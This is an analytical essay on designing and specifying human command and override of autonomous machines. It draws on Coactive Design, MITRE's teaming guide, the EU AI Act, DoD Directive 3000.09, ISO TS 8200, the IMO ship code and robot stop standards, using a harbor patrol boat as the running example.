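Johnson and colleagues say that their whole method takes a collaborative approach to planning and autonomy, which is one of the two remaining challenges. They do not directly address the other, controlling the burden of coordination, although they expect the table to direct effort to where it is most useful. This gap matters because the colors show where help could be useful but not how much it would burden the helper. Each question from Fong's robot interrupts someone, and a designer who supports every yellow and green relationship in a large table could overwhelm the operator with requests, even helpful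 ones.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Scales descended from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation were already a popular tool for dividing work between people and machines. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson and colleagues argue that nearly all established approaches to human-machine cooperation, from supervisory control to adjustable autonomy, use such levels to assess machines and allocate tasks. They wanted to replace the levels as the basis for design.

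Their main objection is that a level specifies who does or decides something but not what each party needs from the other. Fong's robot would be near level 6, since it goes ahead if the person doesn't respond in time. A designer who knew only the level would not know to show the person a picture of the obstacle, or what else changes when the robot moves up or down a level. Sheridan himself explained, forty years after the original report, that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

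Defenders reply that the critics have misunderstood what levels are for. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, sides with two defenders, David Kaber and Mica Endsley. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of the situation. They add that a system can change level while it runs, and that designers have to decide how much to automate, whether or not they call it a level.

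The point about changing levels answers the objection that the scales fix each party's role in advance. It is a weaker answer to Johnson and colleagues, because a boat that switches between levels 5 and 6 during the night still needs a way to make the switch obvious to its operator. The claim about research is more important, because a scale that reliably predicted human performance would be valuable to designers even if it left out the details.

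Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the scales can do this for complex work. They are replying to Kaber, who conceded that the evidence was inconsistent but defended levels as convenient and as the best guidance available until someone produced a replacement. They criticize a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, only four of which tested anyone other than students, and consider those four alongside their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators. Of the 15 correlations reported between the degree of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness, 12 were zero, meaning that the experiment found no statistically significant difference. A small study can miss a real effect, so the figures don't show that levels are irrelevant in complex work, but they give designers little basis for predictions.

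Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines wrote policies around a strict hierarchy of levels of automation and later dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off in combinations that have no natural order. They add that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes. But they do not advocate Coactive Design, and they warn against fixing on any single idea, including teamwork.

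Coactive Design has no better record of prediction. Johnson's team won a simulated robotics contest with it in 2013, but a win can't show how much was due to the method and how much to the talent of the people using it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. They claim that the method provides a repeatable procedure and reasonable criteria for judging the results.

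A designer can also use both tools. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, proposes using levels at the concept stage, to identify feasible divisions of work, and Coactive Design for detailed design and prototype testing. He notes that Coactive Design needs data on what each party can do and on the planned flow of work, which a team may not have at the start. This order makes sense for the harbor authority, which might first decide that the boat will generally act unless the operator objects, and then work out what the operator must see to object in time.

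Researchers still use levels of automation for such boats. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO built two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats (*Designing by Degree*, 2026). In one, the automation proposed tasks and the human chose among them (level 4 on an eight-level scale). In the other, the human set goals and the automation generated and carried out the tasks (level 6). Two naval experts worked through a scenario of increasing urgency and did not consistently prefer either interface. The researchers then built a mixed version and showed it to two more experts. This version let the boats gather and filter information largely by themselves but required human approval for safety-critical actions. The experts preferred different levels for different stages of a decision.

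Four experts are too few to settle much, but the result gives some support to Johnson and colleagues' position, since the designers ended up considering the work step by step. The labels also obscured an important detail. The mixed design describes safety-critical actions as "human-approved", but the boats may also act once a visible countdown expires, so an operator who has stepped away from the screen would be treated as having approved the action. A requirement that specified what happens when nobody answers would make this problem obvious.

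### From a table to a list of requirements

Engineers outside Johnson's team have used the method to write requirements. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016) applied the method to a US Marine Corps project in which a small team of Marines would carry out reconnaissance with air and ground robots. Zach, a Marine captain, wrote this master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He visited Johnson's institute twice, first to learn the method and then to have his use of it checked.

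He organized the tasks around the six steps that Marines already use to plan a mission. For each capacity, he considered the aircraft, the ground vehicle and the Marine as performer in turn, with the other two as supporters. That made nine ratings for each capacity, so he added a fifth color, gray, for combinations that did not apply. For example, only the aircraft needs to resolve conflicts over airspace, and the ground vehicle can't help with that. He therefore marked seven of the nine cells gray, leaving only the aircraft as performer and the Marine as supporter.

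Many of the resulting requirements concern what the Marines must tell the machines. For example, if nobody has set a return point for a robot that loses its link, the robot should return to where it last took off. Another requirement is a menu that lists every person and machine in the team in order of command, so that control can pass to the next in line if the leader is hurt.

Zach also wanted the Marines to see how their instructions would affect the flight. He points out that moving the edge of a search area a few millimeters on a tablet might look trivial but could add three hours of flying and a stop to refuel. He proposed a clock beside the map that would show the scanning time as the Marine adjusted the boundary. A simple division of labor, with the Marine choosing the area and the aircraft scanning it, would probably miss this predictability requirement.

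Zach's list of requirements still needed work. He asks for a display that updates a machine's location "periodically, if not continuously", but without a specified update rate, testers couldn't decide whether a display passes. He concentrated on interfaces and behavior, left control algorithms to the project's engineers, and expected later testing to change the requirements. Levels of automation also remained in the method, since one of the first tasks in his tables is for the Marines to set the desired level of autonomy.

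A later project at the same school came closer to a formal specification. Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022), in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, studied drones that a crewed Marine aircraft would launch in flight. They built interdependence tables for tasks from mission analysis to the return to base, derived requirements from them, and attached a separate requirements document. They also fitted the method into a standard systems engineering process, which matters to a buyer who has to trace each requirement to a test. Scot Miller was second reader of Zach's thesis and co-advised the later project, so the two are weak evidence that the method would work well elsewhere. The National Academies counted Johnson's techniques among several promising efforts in an area with few good design methods.

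### Where the method is weak

The colors are the rater's judgments, even though they look objective. Zach writes that his infantry experience heavily influenced his tables. That experience is valuable, but a pilot might have rated the same aircraft differently. The scale also leaves a lot to the rater, because yellow strictly applies to anything short of perfect reliability, which includes every real camera and operator. A camera that misses one dinghy in a thousand gets the same color as one that misses one in three, unless the rater decides the better camera is close enough to green. The colors also don't reflect how serious a failure would be.

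The tables also grow quickly. If every member of a team takes a turn as performer while all the others support, a team of *n* members needs *n*² ratings for each capacity. An operator and one boat need four. Zach's team of three needed nine, and even at that size he had to split his tables across two dozen figures. An operator with six boats would need 49, or 4,900 for a job with a hundred capacities. Designers can reduce the number by rating roles instead of individuals, so that six identical boats share a column, but then the table can't show that one of the boats has a dirty camera.

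Learning systems are harder to rate because their capacities can change without anyone redesigning them. Johnson and colleagues say that each rating describes a particular point in development and that the table has to evolve with the design. Engineers who fit a boat with a stronger engine know which ratings to revisit. If they retrain its vision software on new images, it might get better at recognizing kayaks and worse at recognizing dinghies at dusk, and they would have to test both to find out. A system that works from written instructions may do a step well when the operator phrases the request one way and badly when the phrasing changes, so a single rating for that step could mislead the designer.

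Recent work on AI agents uses the ideas of Coactive Design more than its table. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025), a position paper, adopts Coactive Design as a framework for people and AI agents who share roles and responsibilities. It adds that the framework is hard to put into practice because the agents would need sophisticated models of the context they share with people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) starts from the same theory of joint activity and develops questionnaires that measure how cooperative people perceive an AI partner to be. A designer could use such a questionnaire to notice that something is wrong after an update, though a person might also give high marks to an agreeable partner that contributes little.

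*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers a way to measure interdependence from what the partners do. It describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the action can happen, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Two agents' actions are interdependent if

add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ),

where add(*a*ⱼ) is the set of facts that the giver's action makes true and pre(*a*ᵢ) is the set of facts that the receiver's later action needs. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action has supplied a precondition of the second. The interdependence counts as constructive only if it contributes to the goal and does not loop, as it would if the cooks kept passing the onion back and forth.

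Engineers could count such pairs again after every software update to see whether a retrained agent had stopped handing over work that its partner used. Nobody would have to choose a color. But the count would miss much of the soft interdependence that Johnson and colleagues value. For example, a warning from the harbor boat that it is running late helps the operator plan the night, but it need not be a precondition of anything the operator does next.

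## Command and override in requirements documents, standards and law

An interdependence table still leaves the engineer to write every requirement from scratch. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), from MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the US government, contains general requirements that engineers can adapt to anything from a driverless vehicle to a planning program. McDermott and colleagues observe that researchers have published plenty of guidance on teaming but that developers rarely use it in operational systems. They condensed that guidance into the requirements, nearly all of which include a reference.

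The guide sorts its requirements into ten themes, including the familiar observability, predictability and directability. Directing attention covers alerts and when to interrupt someone. Exploring the solution space means the machine offers distinct options and lets people compare them, and adaptability means it has more than one way to cope with a surprise. Calibrated trust means helping people judge when to rely on the machine, common ground means keeping a shared picture of goals and assumptions, and information presentation covers displays. The last theme, design process, applies to the designers rather than the machine.

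McDermott and colleagues use directability more narrowly than Coactive Design does, to cover only people directing machines. They justify directability by arguing that accountability requires people to be able to stop, redirect, override or manually control the machine.

### From an interview to a requirement

The first of the method's three steps is to interview people who do the job or train others to do it. McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five people for each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews of about 90 minutes each. The interviewer asks, for example, about a time when the system's behavior was confusing, or what the person would *not* want an intelligent robot like C-3PO to do.

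In the second step, analysts read the notes and tag each statement with the themes it concerns. One person interviewed about an army planning tool wanted to be able to override its route analysis, because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. The analysts tagged this as directability.

The third step is to write the requirements. An engineer can start from a general requirement and use the interviews to make it specific. The guide's example is a telescope that runs itself. The general requirement, that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks to achieve operational goals, becomes two specific ones: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can redirect the system if it starts to close the dome. Engineers can also start from the interviews, grouping similar quotations and turning each group into a "user story" that records who wants something and why. User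 stories preserve the reason for a request, but requirements are easier to test.

Interviews are quicker than rating every capacity of every team member, but they reveal only what people remember or can imagine, and operators have no experience of overriding a machine that hasn't been built. The guide therefore includes questions for evaluating a system once there is something to use. MITRE tried these questions in 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a military prototype for commanding many uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays".

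The prototype had an override that let operators pause or cancel a play from a menu. The evaluation still found that canceling and recalling plays should be easier and faster. When the software started a play by itself, the play appeared in the list without explanation, and the operator had to investigate why. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. A requirement for an override alone would not have addressed any of these three problems.

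### The operator's privileges

The guide has a group of general requirements on the operator's "privilege" over the system. The machine shall let the operator override it and take partial or full manual control. It may start actions on its own, but it shall let the operator stop or redirect it. It shall not remove the operator from the command role, or prevent or hinder the operator from exceeding normal operating limits when the operator considers that necessary.

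McDermott and colleagues take the requirements on overriding and stopping from a 2014 conference paper on human-automation teamwork by J. Joe and colleagues. For the command role and the operating limits, they cite Charles Billings's 1997 book *Aviation Automation*. Billings had worked on the subject for years at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the book expanded his earlier technical papers.

The requirement about limits makes the most sense in a cockpit. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) described new airliners whose flight controls prevented pilots from leaving a predetermined "envelope" of safe flight. The report lists subordination among the attributes of good aircraft automation. It also discusses accidents in which automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe at the time, such as the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 while landing at Bangalore. Limits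 protect the aircraft in situations its designers foresaw, but in others a pilot might reasonably choose to overstress the wings to avoid hitting a hillside. The harbor operator might likewise run the boat's engine too hot for a minute to get out of the ferry's way.

The guide is less consistent about who has final authority. It follows Billings in telling designers to limit the automation's authority so that the automation always stays subordinate to the operator. But it also tells them to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, following a 2004 paper on trust by John Lee and Katrina See.

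Good examples support both pieces of advice. When Billings wrote his 1991 report, the ground-proximity devices on airliners only warned pilots, and accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground had fallen sharply since the devices were introduced in 1975. One of the guide's examples is a later system, Auto-GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up by itself. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move closer together as the danger grows, and the system takes over when they touch, which is the last moment when a maneuver can still work. If the system needed the pilot's approval, it couldn't help a pilot who had passed out.

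McDermott and colleagues warn that their requirements may contradict each other, since they don't expect any one system to meet them all. An engineer can reconcile some contradictions by giving the operator and the system authority at different times. The harbor operator could decide before the patrol whether the boat may avoid collisions by itself. If so, the boat would have final authority only in the few seconds when no operator could react. It would remain subordinate in the weaker sense that people gave it the authority to act.

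This doesn't resolve every case. Suppose the operator steers close to the pier to reach a swimmer, and the collision-avoidance software steers away. The requirement about limits favors the operator, while Lee and See's advice could favor the software. Another requirement, which the guide takes from a paper by Fong and colleagues, is that the machine shall maintain its own safety when it receives incorrect information, which arguably includes an operator's mistaken order. Somebody has to decide which rule takes precedence and should record that decision in the requirement itself.

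### Rewriting "the operator shall be able to override"

The general override requirement is nearly impossible to fail. A boat would pass even if it took two minutes to obey the operator, or if it obeyed at once but then drifted into the ferry channel. The table below replaces this requirement with ones that a tester could check. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
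| Who may override? | The boat shall obey overrides only from the operator who holds command of it and from the harbor master. If their orders conflict, it shall obey the harbor master. |
| In which modes? | The boat shall carry out overrides in every mode except an automatic collision-avoidance turn. Such a turn shall last no more than 8 seconds, and the boat shall carry out any waiting order when it ends. |
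| How fast? | Outside such a turn, the boat shall begin to carry out at least 99% of overrides within 2 seconds of the moment the operator presses the control. |
| What state follows? | After "break off", the boat shall reach a holding point outside the ferry channel within 90 seconds. It shall stay within 15 meters of that point until it receives another order. |
| What does the operator see? | Within 3 seconds, the console shall show that the boat has accepted the order or explain why it has not. It shall also show when the boat reaches the holding point. |
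| What if the command fails? | If no acceptance arrives within 3 seconds, the console shall sound an alarm and resend the order on a backup radio. If the boat receives no signal from the console for 10 seconds, it shall go to a holding point by itself. |

Under the row on modes, this boat's software has final authority for up to eight seconds, and the operator has it the rest of the time. A harbor authority that expects its operators to rescue swimmers might choose differently.

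The opening example of a requirement gave the boat ten seconds from *receiving* an override, which leaves out any radio delay. A supplier could meet that requirement with a link that takes a minute to deliver each order. A stricter version would count the ten seconds from when the operator presses the control, but it would still leave out the time the operator takes to notice that something is wrong, which the boat's builder can influence only through the display.

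The 99% figure also determines how much testing the authority must pay for. If 1% of responses were late, the chance of seeing no late response in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. A tester who runs 299 trials without a late response can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are late. At one trial a minute, that takes about five hours. The claim holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so trials beside the dock on a calm morning would be weak evidence of how the system responds on a wet night at the far end of the harbor.

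The other numbers should also be based on conditions in the harbor. A ferry at 20 knots covers about 100 meters in ten seconds. If the boat patrols closer than that to the channel, ten seconds of silence may be too long for it to wait before moving away.

The last row covers a failure of the link, which the operator might otherwise learn about only when the boat fails to respond to an order. McDermott and colleagues suggest going further, with an example of a system that fails gracefully. It warns the operator at the first signs of trouble with the link, projects where the vehicle will be, and estimates when contact will resume. The harbor authority could add a row for each of these.

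### Four instruments

This task is harder for people who write laws and standards, because they have to cover many machines at once. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), numbered TS 8200, is a technical specification from two international standards bodies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The text is in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

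| Instrument | What must be possible | For whom | How to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely | People assigned to oversee it | A conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Commanders and operators | Testing, legal review and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials |
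| TS 8200 | Observe the system's state and transfer control | Organizations that develop or use AI | Verification and validation by whoever adopts it |
| IMO code | Understand and supervise the ship's systems, and intervene or override | The master, and the crew and remote operators responsible for the ship | Surveys, tests and certificates |

None of the four texts was written for harbor patrol boats. The boat is unarmed, it isn't a cargo ship, and it doesn't obviously fit the EU's list of high-risk uses. TS 8200 could apply to its software, but only if the harbor authority or the builder chose to adopt it. The override requirements would therefore become binding through the authority's contract with the builder, and the authority could borrow from all four texts when writing it.

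### Autonomous ships

The IMO code comes closest to the requirements in the override table. It defines "override" as taking over control of functions operated autonomously or remotely. The crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should be able to take over in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption. They should also have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take control.

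Every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene when necessary, whatever mode the ship is in. The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Under the code, a ship that can no longer operate within its stated capabilities and limits should enter a predefined "fallback state" and notify its crew and remote operators. The procedure for entering that state should be testable. The ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time if the risk assessment shows a need for it.

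To show compliance, the owner takes the ship through an approval process that runs from preliminary design to operation. An initial survey tests the ship's autonomous functions and its connection to any remote operations center. A software update that could affect the system's compatibility, security or stability may trigger another survey. Each center needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates, and adding a second ship to a center approved for one may also mean reviewing the original approval. The ship should keep its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions.

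This requires a working ability, which a surveyor can test by sending an override and watching what the ship does. But "ample time" has no set length, so the owner and the ship's flag state (the country where it is registered) have to agree on what it means for a particular ship, and a lenient flag state could accept very little.

Under one provision, the crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, because autonomous operation has limits. No one can always meet this standard. A remote operator with no link can't take over anything. Even with a good link, it is hard to stay prepared, since people tend to monitor poorly when a highly autonomous system gives them little practice, as McDermott and colleagues point out. The fallback states partly address this problem by making the ship safe without help. But the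 master is still responsible during that time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should answer only for what they can affect.

The code is also voluntary for now. It took effect on July 1, 2026, and IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on January 1, 2032. Until then, governments can test it and decide how far to apply it. It excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

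### Controllability as a technical specification

TS 8200 treats control as something engineers can design and improve. It covers the system's observable states and the transitions between them, the process and cost of transferring control, the reaction to uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to verify and validate each of these.

Requirements should address the transfer of control. When the harbor operator takes the joystick for the tight turn at the fuel dock, the boat and the operator might both be steering for a moment, or neither might be. The transfer also includes the few seconds the operator needs to get a feel for the current. If the requirement is only that the boat shall release the steering within two seconds, the handover could meet it even if the boat hit the dock during the third second.

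ISO/IEC describe the document as a basic framework. It is meant for companies, government agencies and nonprofits at every stage of an AI system's life, so it could hardly set one time limit for all their systems. It is on sale to anyone for 159 Swiss francs, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. A harbor authority that cited it in a contract would have a good list of subjects to cover, but would still have to set its own numerical limits to decide whether the boat had passed.

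### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. Stand-alone examples include software for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Overriding such software usually means disregarding its output, as when a recruiter interviews an applicant despite a low score, rather than stopping a moving machine.

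The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These abilities are required only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A separate article requires organizations that use the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

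These duties were to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to move the date to December 2, 2027. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the change on June 29. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the new date is August 2, 2028. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the original proposal, human oversight is among the obligations with new dates, and their substance would not change.

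Article 14 does not yet apply. Once it does, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside body. Providers that follow the EU's official technical standards will also be presumed to comply. Those standards could settle many of the details that Article 14 leaves open, such as how quickly a system must stop. The European Parliament said the delay was needed so that standards and support measures could be put in place.

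The wording does require an ability that works in practice, since people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*. A provider can design and test a stop button, but it has much less influence over the overseer's workload. A recruiter with 300 applications to review in a morning has less than a minute for each. The button to reverse a score may work perfectly, but the recruiter has little chance to work out when to use it. The recruiter's employer can fix this more easily than the provider can, so an assessment of the software alone would miss the problem.

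### Weapons and "meaningful human control"

Directive 3000.09 distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means they are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

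Only this last definition requires that an operator be able to stop an attack in progress. An autonomous weapon can comply without that ability if its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders might exercise their judgment before launch, by choosing where and when to attack. The weapon must then complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commanders' intentions, or break off or request more input. All these weapons also need clear procedures for turning their functions on and off. Another principle calls for the ability to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways, but it sets no time limit.

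To establish compliance, the Department of Defense requires a legal review and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. By the second review, tests must have shown that the system and its operators' training allow appropriate human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior officials' reviews if there is an urgent military need.

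Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior reviews when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against certain threats, such as incoming missiles. This makes the quality of the override especially important. The exemption appears to cover the C-RAM gun, with its half-second override. If so, a weapon might avoid the senior reviews partly because it has an override that hardly anyone could use in time.

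Officials who review a weapon have no fixed standard for the human role in its use. The directive's glossary defines "fielding" and "failure" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing an opportunity to clarify ambiguities from the 2012 version. Defining different levels for different weapons would answer the possible objection that no single level suits both a gun that shoots down rockets and a drone that hunts tanks for an hour.

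In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A statute would give the phrase more force than a directive does, because a department can rewrite its own directive without an act of Congress.

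Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 14 uses. They have pressed for it in UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists it with "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as terms for how much agency humans have over weapons.

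The phrase sounds stricter than the American one. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, but "control" suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. "Meaningful" also seems to rule out a token role, such as having half a second to veto. But "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate", and two governments could accept the phrase while disagreeing about whether the C-RAM's operator has such control.

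The phrase would need the same details as the harbor boat's override to work as a legal test. A treaty could specify which decisions a person must make, what they must be able to see, and how long they must have to decide. It could also limit each attack to a stated area and number of minutes, and require the weapon to break off if it lost contact with its operator. Inspectors could check a weapon against these rules without first agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

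## How commands and overrides work inside the machine

A rule that a weapon must break off when it loses contact, or that a boat must obey within two seconds, depends on the machinery that carries it out. An order passes through several pieces of software between the operator and the motors, and each can delay, change or discard it.

### From the console to the rudder

Suppose the harbor operator sees the boat heading for a dredging barge and clicks on a safer spot 400 meters to the east. The console turns the click into a message containing the coordinates, the operator's identity, the time and a serial number. If the console draws the new route on the map before sending the message, the operator may notice a mistake, such as a spot on the wrong side of a breakwater.

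When the message arrives, the boat authenticates it by checking that it came from someone entitled to give orders. The console and the boat can share a secret key for this purpose. The console uses the key to calculate a short code from the message, and the boat repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, someone has forged the message or the radio has garbled it. The code alone would not stop an attacker who recorded last night's "return to dock" command and played it back, so the boat also rejects any message whose serial number it has already seen.

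The boat then checks the order against its limits, such as water depth, remaining fuel and any areas closed to it. If the order breaks a limit, the software can refuse it, ask the operator to confirm it, or substitute the nearest allowed order. Substituting the boat's top speed of 35 knots for an order of 40 does little harm. But if the software moves a destination out of the shallows without telling the operator, the operator will wonder why the boat has gone somewhere else. To meet MITRE's requirement that operators be able to exceed normal limits, this check would also need an override, such as a second confirmation.

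An order that passes still competes with other commands. The patrol plan may call for the north pier, the collision-avoidance software may be steering around a tug, and the harbor master may have sent an order a second earlier. Engineers call the choice among them arbitration. The simplest method is a fixed ranking, with collision avoidance first, followed by the harbor master, the operator and the patrol plan. A ranking is easy to test, but the highest-ranked active command overrides all the others, so the operator's orders have no effect while the software is steering around the tug.

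Another method is a filter that changes the operator's order only as much as safety requires. One such filter, a control barrier function, starts from a quantity *h* that stays positive while the boat is safe, such as the distance to the pier minus a margin of 10 meters. The filter picks the speed and heading closest to the operator's order that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. This lets the boat approach the pier, but more and more slowly. If α is 0.1 per second, a boat 50 meters from the pier has an *h* of 40 and may close in at up to 4 meters per second. At 20 meters, *h* is 10 and the limit is 1 meter per second. The boat never crosses the margin, even if the operator holds the throttle open, provided that it measures its position correctly and can slow down fast enough. An operator trying to reach a swimmer beside the pier would need a way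 to shrink the margin.

Once an order has taken priority over any others, the control software converts it into rudder angles and throttle settings, which it corrects many times a second as wind and current push the boat around. The boat should confirm separately that it has received, accepted and completed each order. The last confirmation should come from sensors. If the console displays "turning east" merely because the operator ordered a turn, a boat with a jammed rudder will appear to be turning until it hits the barge.

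An override can follow the same path as other commands, but a stop order should not be delayed by a large map update or depend on a computer that may have frozen. Engineers can avoid both problems by giving the stop order its own circuit to the motors that bypasses the main computer.

### Four levels of command

The operator clicked on the map and left the boat to set its own rudder angles. The operator could have given a more detailed order or a much broader one.

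| Level | Example | Communication needed | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder or joint | "Rudder 10 degrees left", or for a robot arm, "Bend the elbow 5 degrees" | Several commands a second, with live video and little delay | Constant |
| Waypoint | "Go to this point at 8 knots" | A short message every few minutes, and position reports | Frequent, because the operator plans every leg |
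| Task | "Search the north pier" | One message per task, and reports of progress and problems | Occasional, mainly when the boat finishes or gets stuck |
| Goal with constraints | "Keep the fuel dock clear until six, and stay out of the ferry channel" | One message per shift, and reports of anything unusual | Little during the run, but a lot beforehand to get the constraints right |

Steering a boat by joystick at ten commands a second takes 288,000 commands in an eight-hour patrol, while sending a waypoint every five minutes takes 96. Joystick control is also the first to become unusable when the link gets worse. At 8 knots, the boat travels about 8 meters during a two-second delay, so the operator is always responding to where the boat was. A waypoint usually works just as well if it arrives two seconds late.

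The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) reported that pilots controlled most of its remotely piloted aircraft manually, from waypoint to waypoint or through flight management computers. It called for aircraft that could do more for themselves, partly because jamming can make direct control unreliable. Operators can also command uncrewed vehicles at the task level by calling "plays." In one interface shown in the second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), the operator specifies a play and a type of vehicle, and the software generates the plan.

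Broader commands leave more for the machine to fill in, and it may do so in ways the operator didn't intend. A boat ordered to keep the fuel dock clear might block the barge that delivers the fuel. The operator then has to step in, often at a lower level, by setting a waypoint or taking the joystick. The designer has to decide what happens to the original order during the override. If the boat only suspends the order, it may turn back toward the barge as soon as the operator lets go of the joystick, but if it cancels the order, the dock is left unguarded.

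### Three kinds of stop

The most familiar override is "stop", and machinery safety standards define three categories of it. A category 0 stop, which Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* calls an uncontrolled stop, cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the safety system then monitors whether the robot stays where it stopped.

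If a factory arm is swinging a car door toward a worker, cutting the power at once doesn't depend on the arm's motion-control software, which may have caused the problem. A controlled stop slows the arm smoothly and is less likely to shake the door loose, but it relies on the controls still working. Keeping the power on after the arm stops lets it hold its position precisely and resume quickly, but another fault could set it moving while the worker is leaning over it.

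A robot makes an emergency stop when a person presses a button, and a protective stop when a sensor detects someone in the way. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* allows either to be category 0 or category 1, so both end with the power off. It also warns against using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. This makes sense because the button does nothing until somebody notices the danger and reaches it.

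ISO revised the main international standard for industrial robots in 2025. The first part, ISO 10218-1, published in February, covers the robot itself (ISO, 2025). Its requirements for stopping include emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, notes that the new series calls for a safety function for the normal stop, which workers use at the end of a shift, as European machinery law already did.

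### Machines that are dangerous when they stop

A factory arm bolted to the floor stays up when the power goes off because its brakes hold the joints, but a humanoid robot may fall over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the engineering society IEEE. Even with the power off and every joint braked, a humanoid is not necessarily in a safe state, according to the study, because it may lock in an unstable pose. The humanoids surveyed averaged 66 kilograms in weight and 163 centimeters in height, and one that topples could trap a child underneath it.

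Category 0 and category 1 stops can therefore both make the robot fall unless it first kneels, sits or lies down. A category 2 stop keeps the robot balancing, but it depends on sensors and software that may be the reason for stopping. Balancing can also hurt someone, because the robot may have to step or fling out an arm to avoid falling. Many safety standards require that a stop create no new hazards, and Prather and Keller note that these recovery movements could create them.

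They sketch one way around the problem, as an illustration and not a recommended standard. When a person comes near, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost motionless, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. It keeps a clear zone around itself with a radius equal to its own height, adjusted for its speed. This approach would keep the robot from doing the jobs people most want humanoids for, such as helping someone out of bed.

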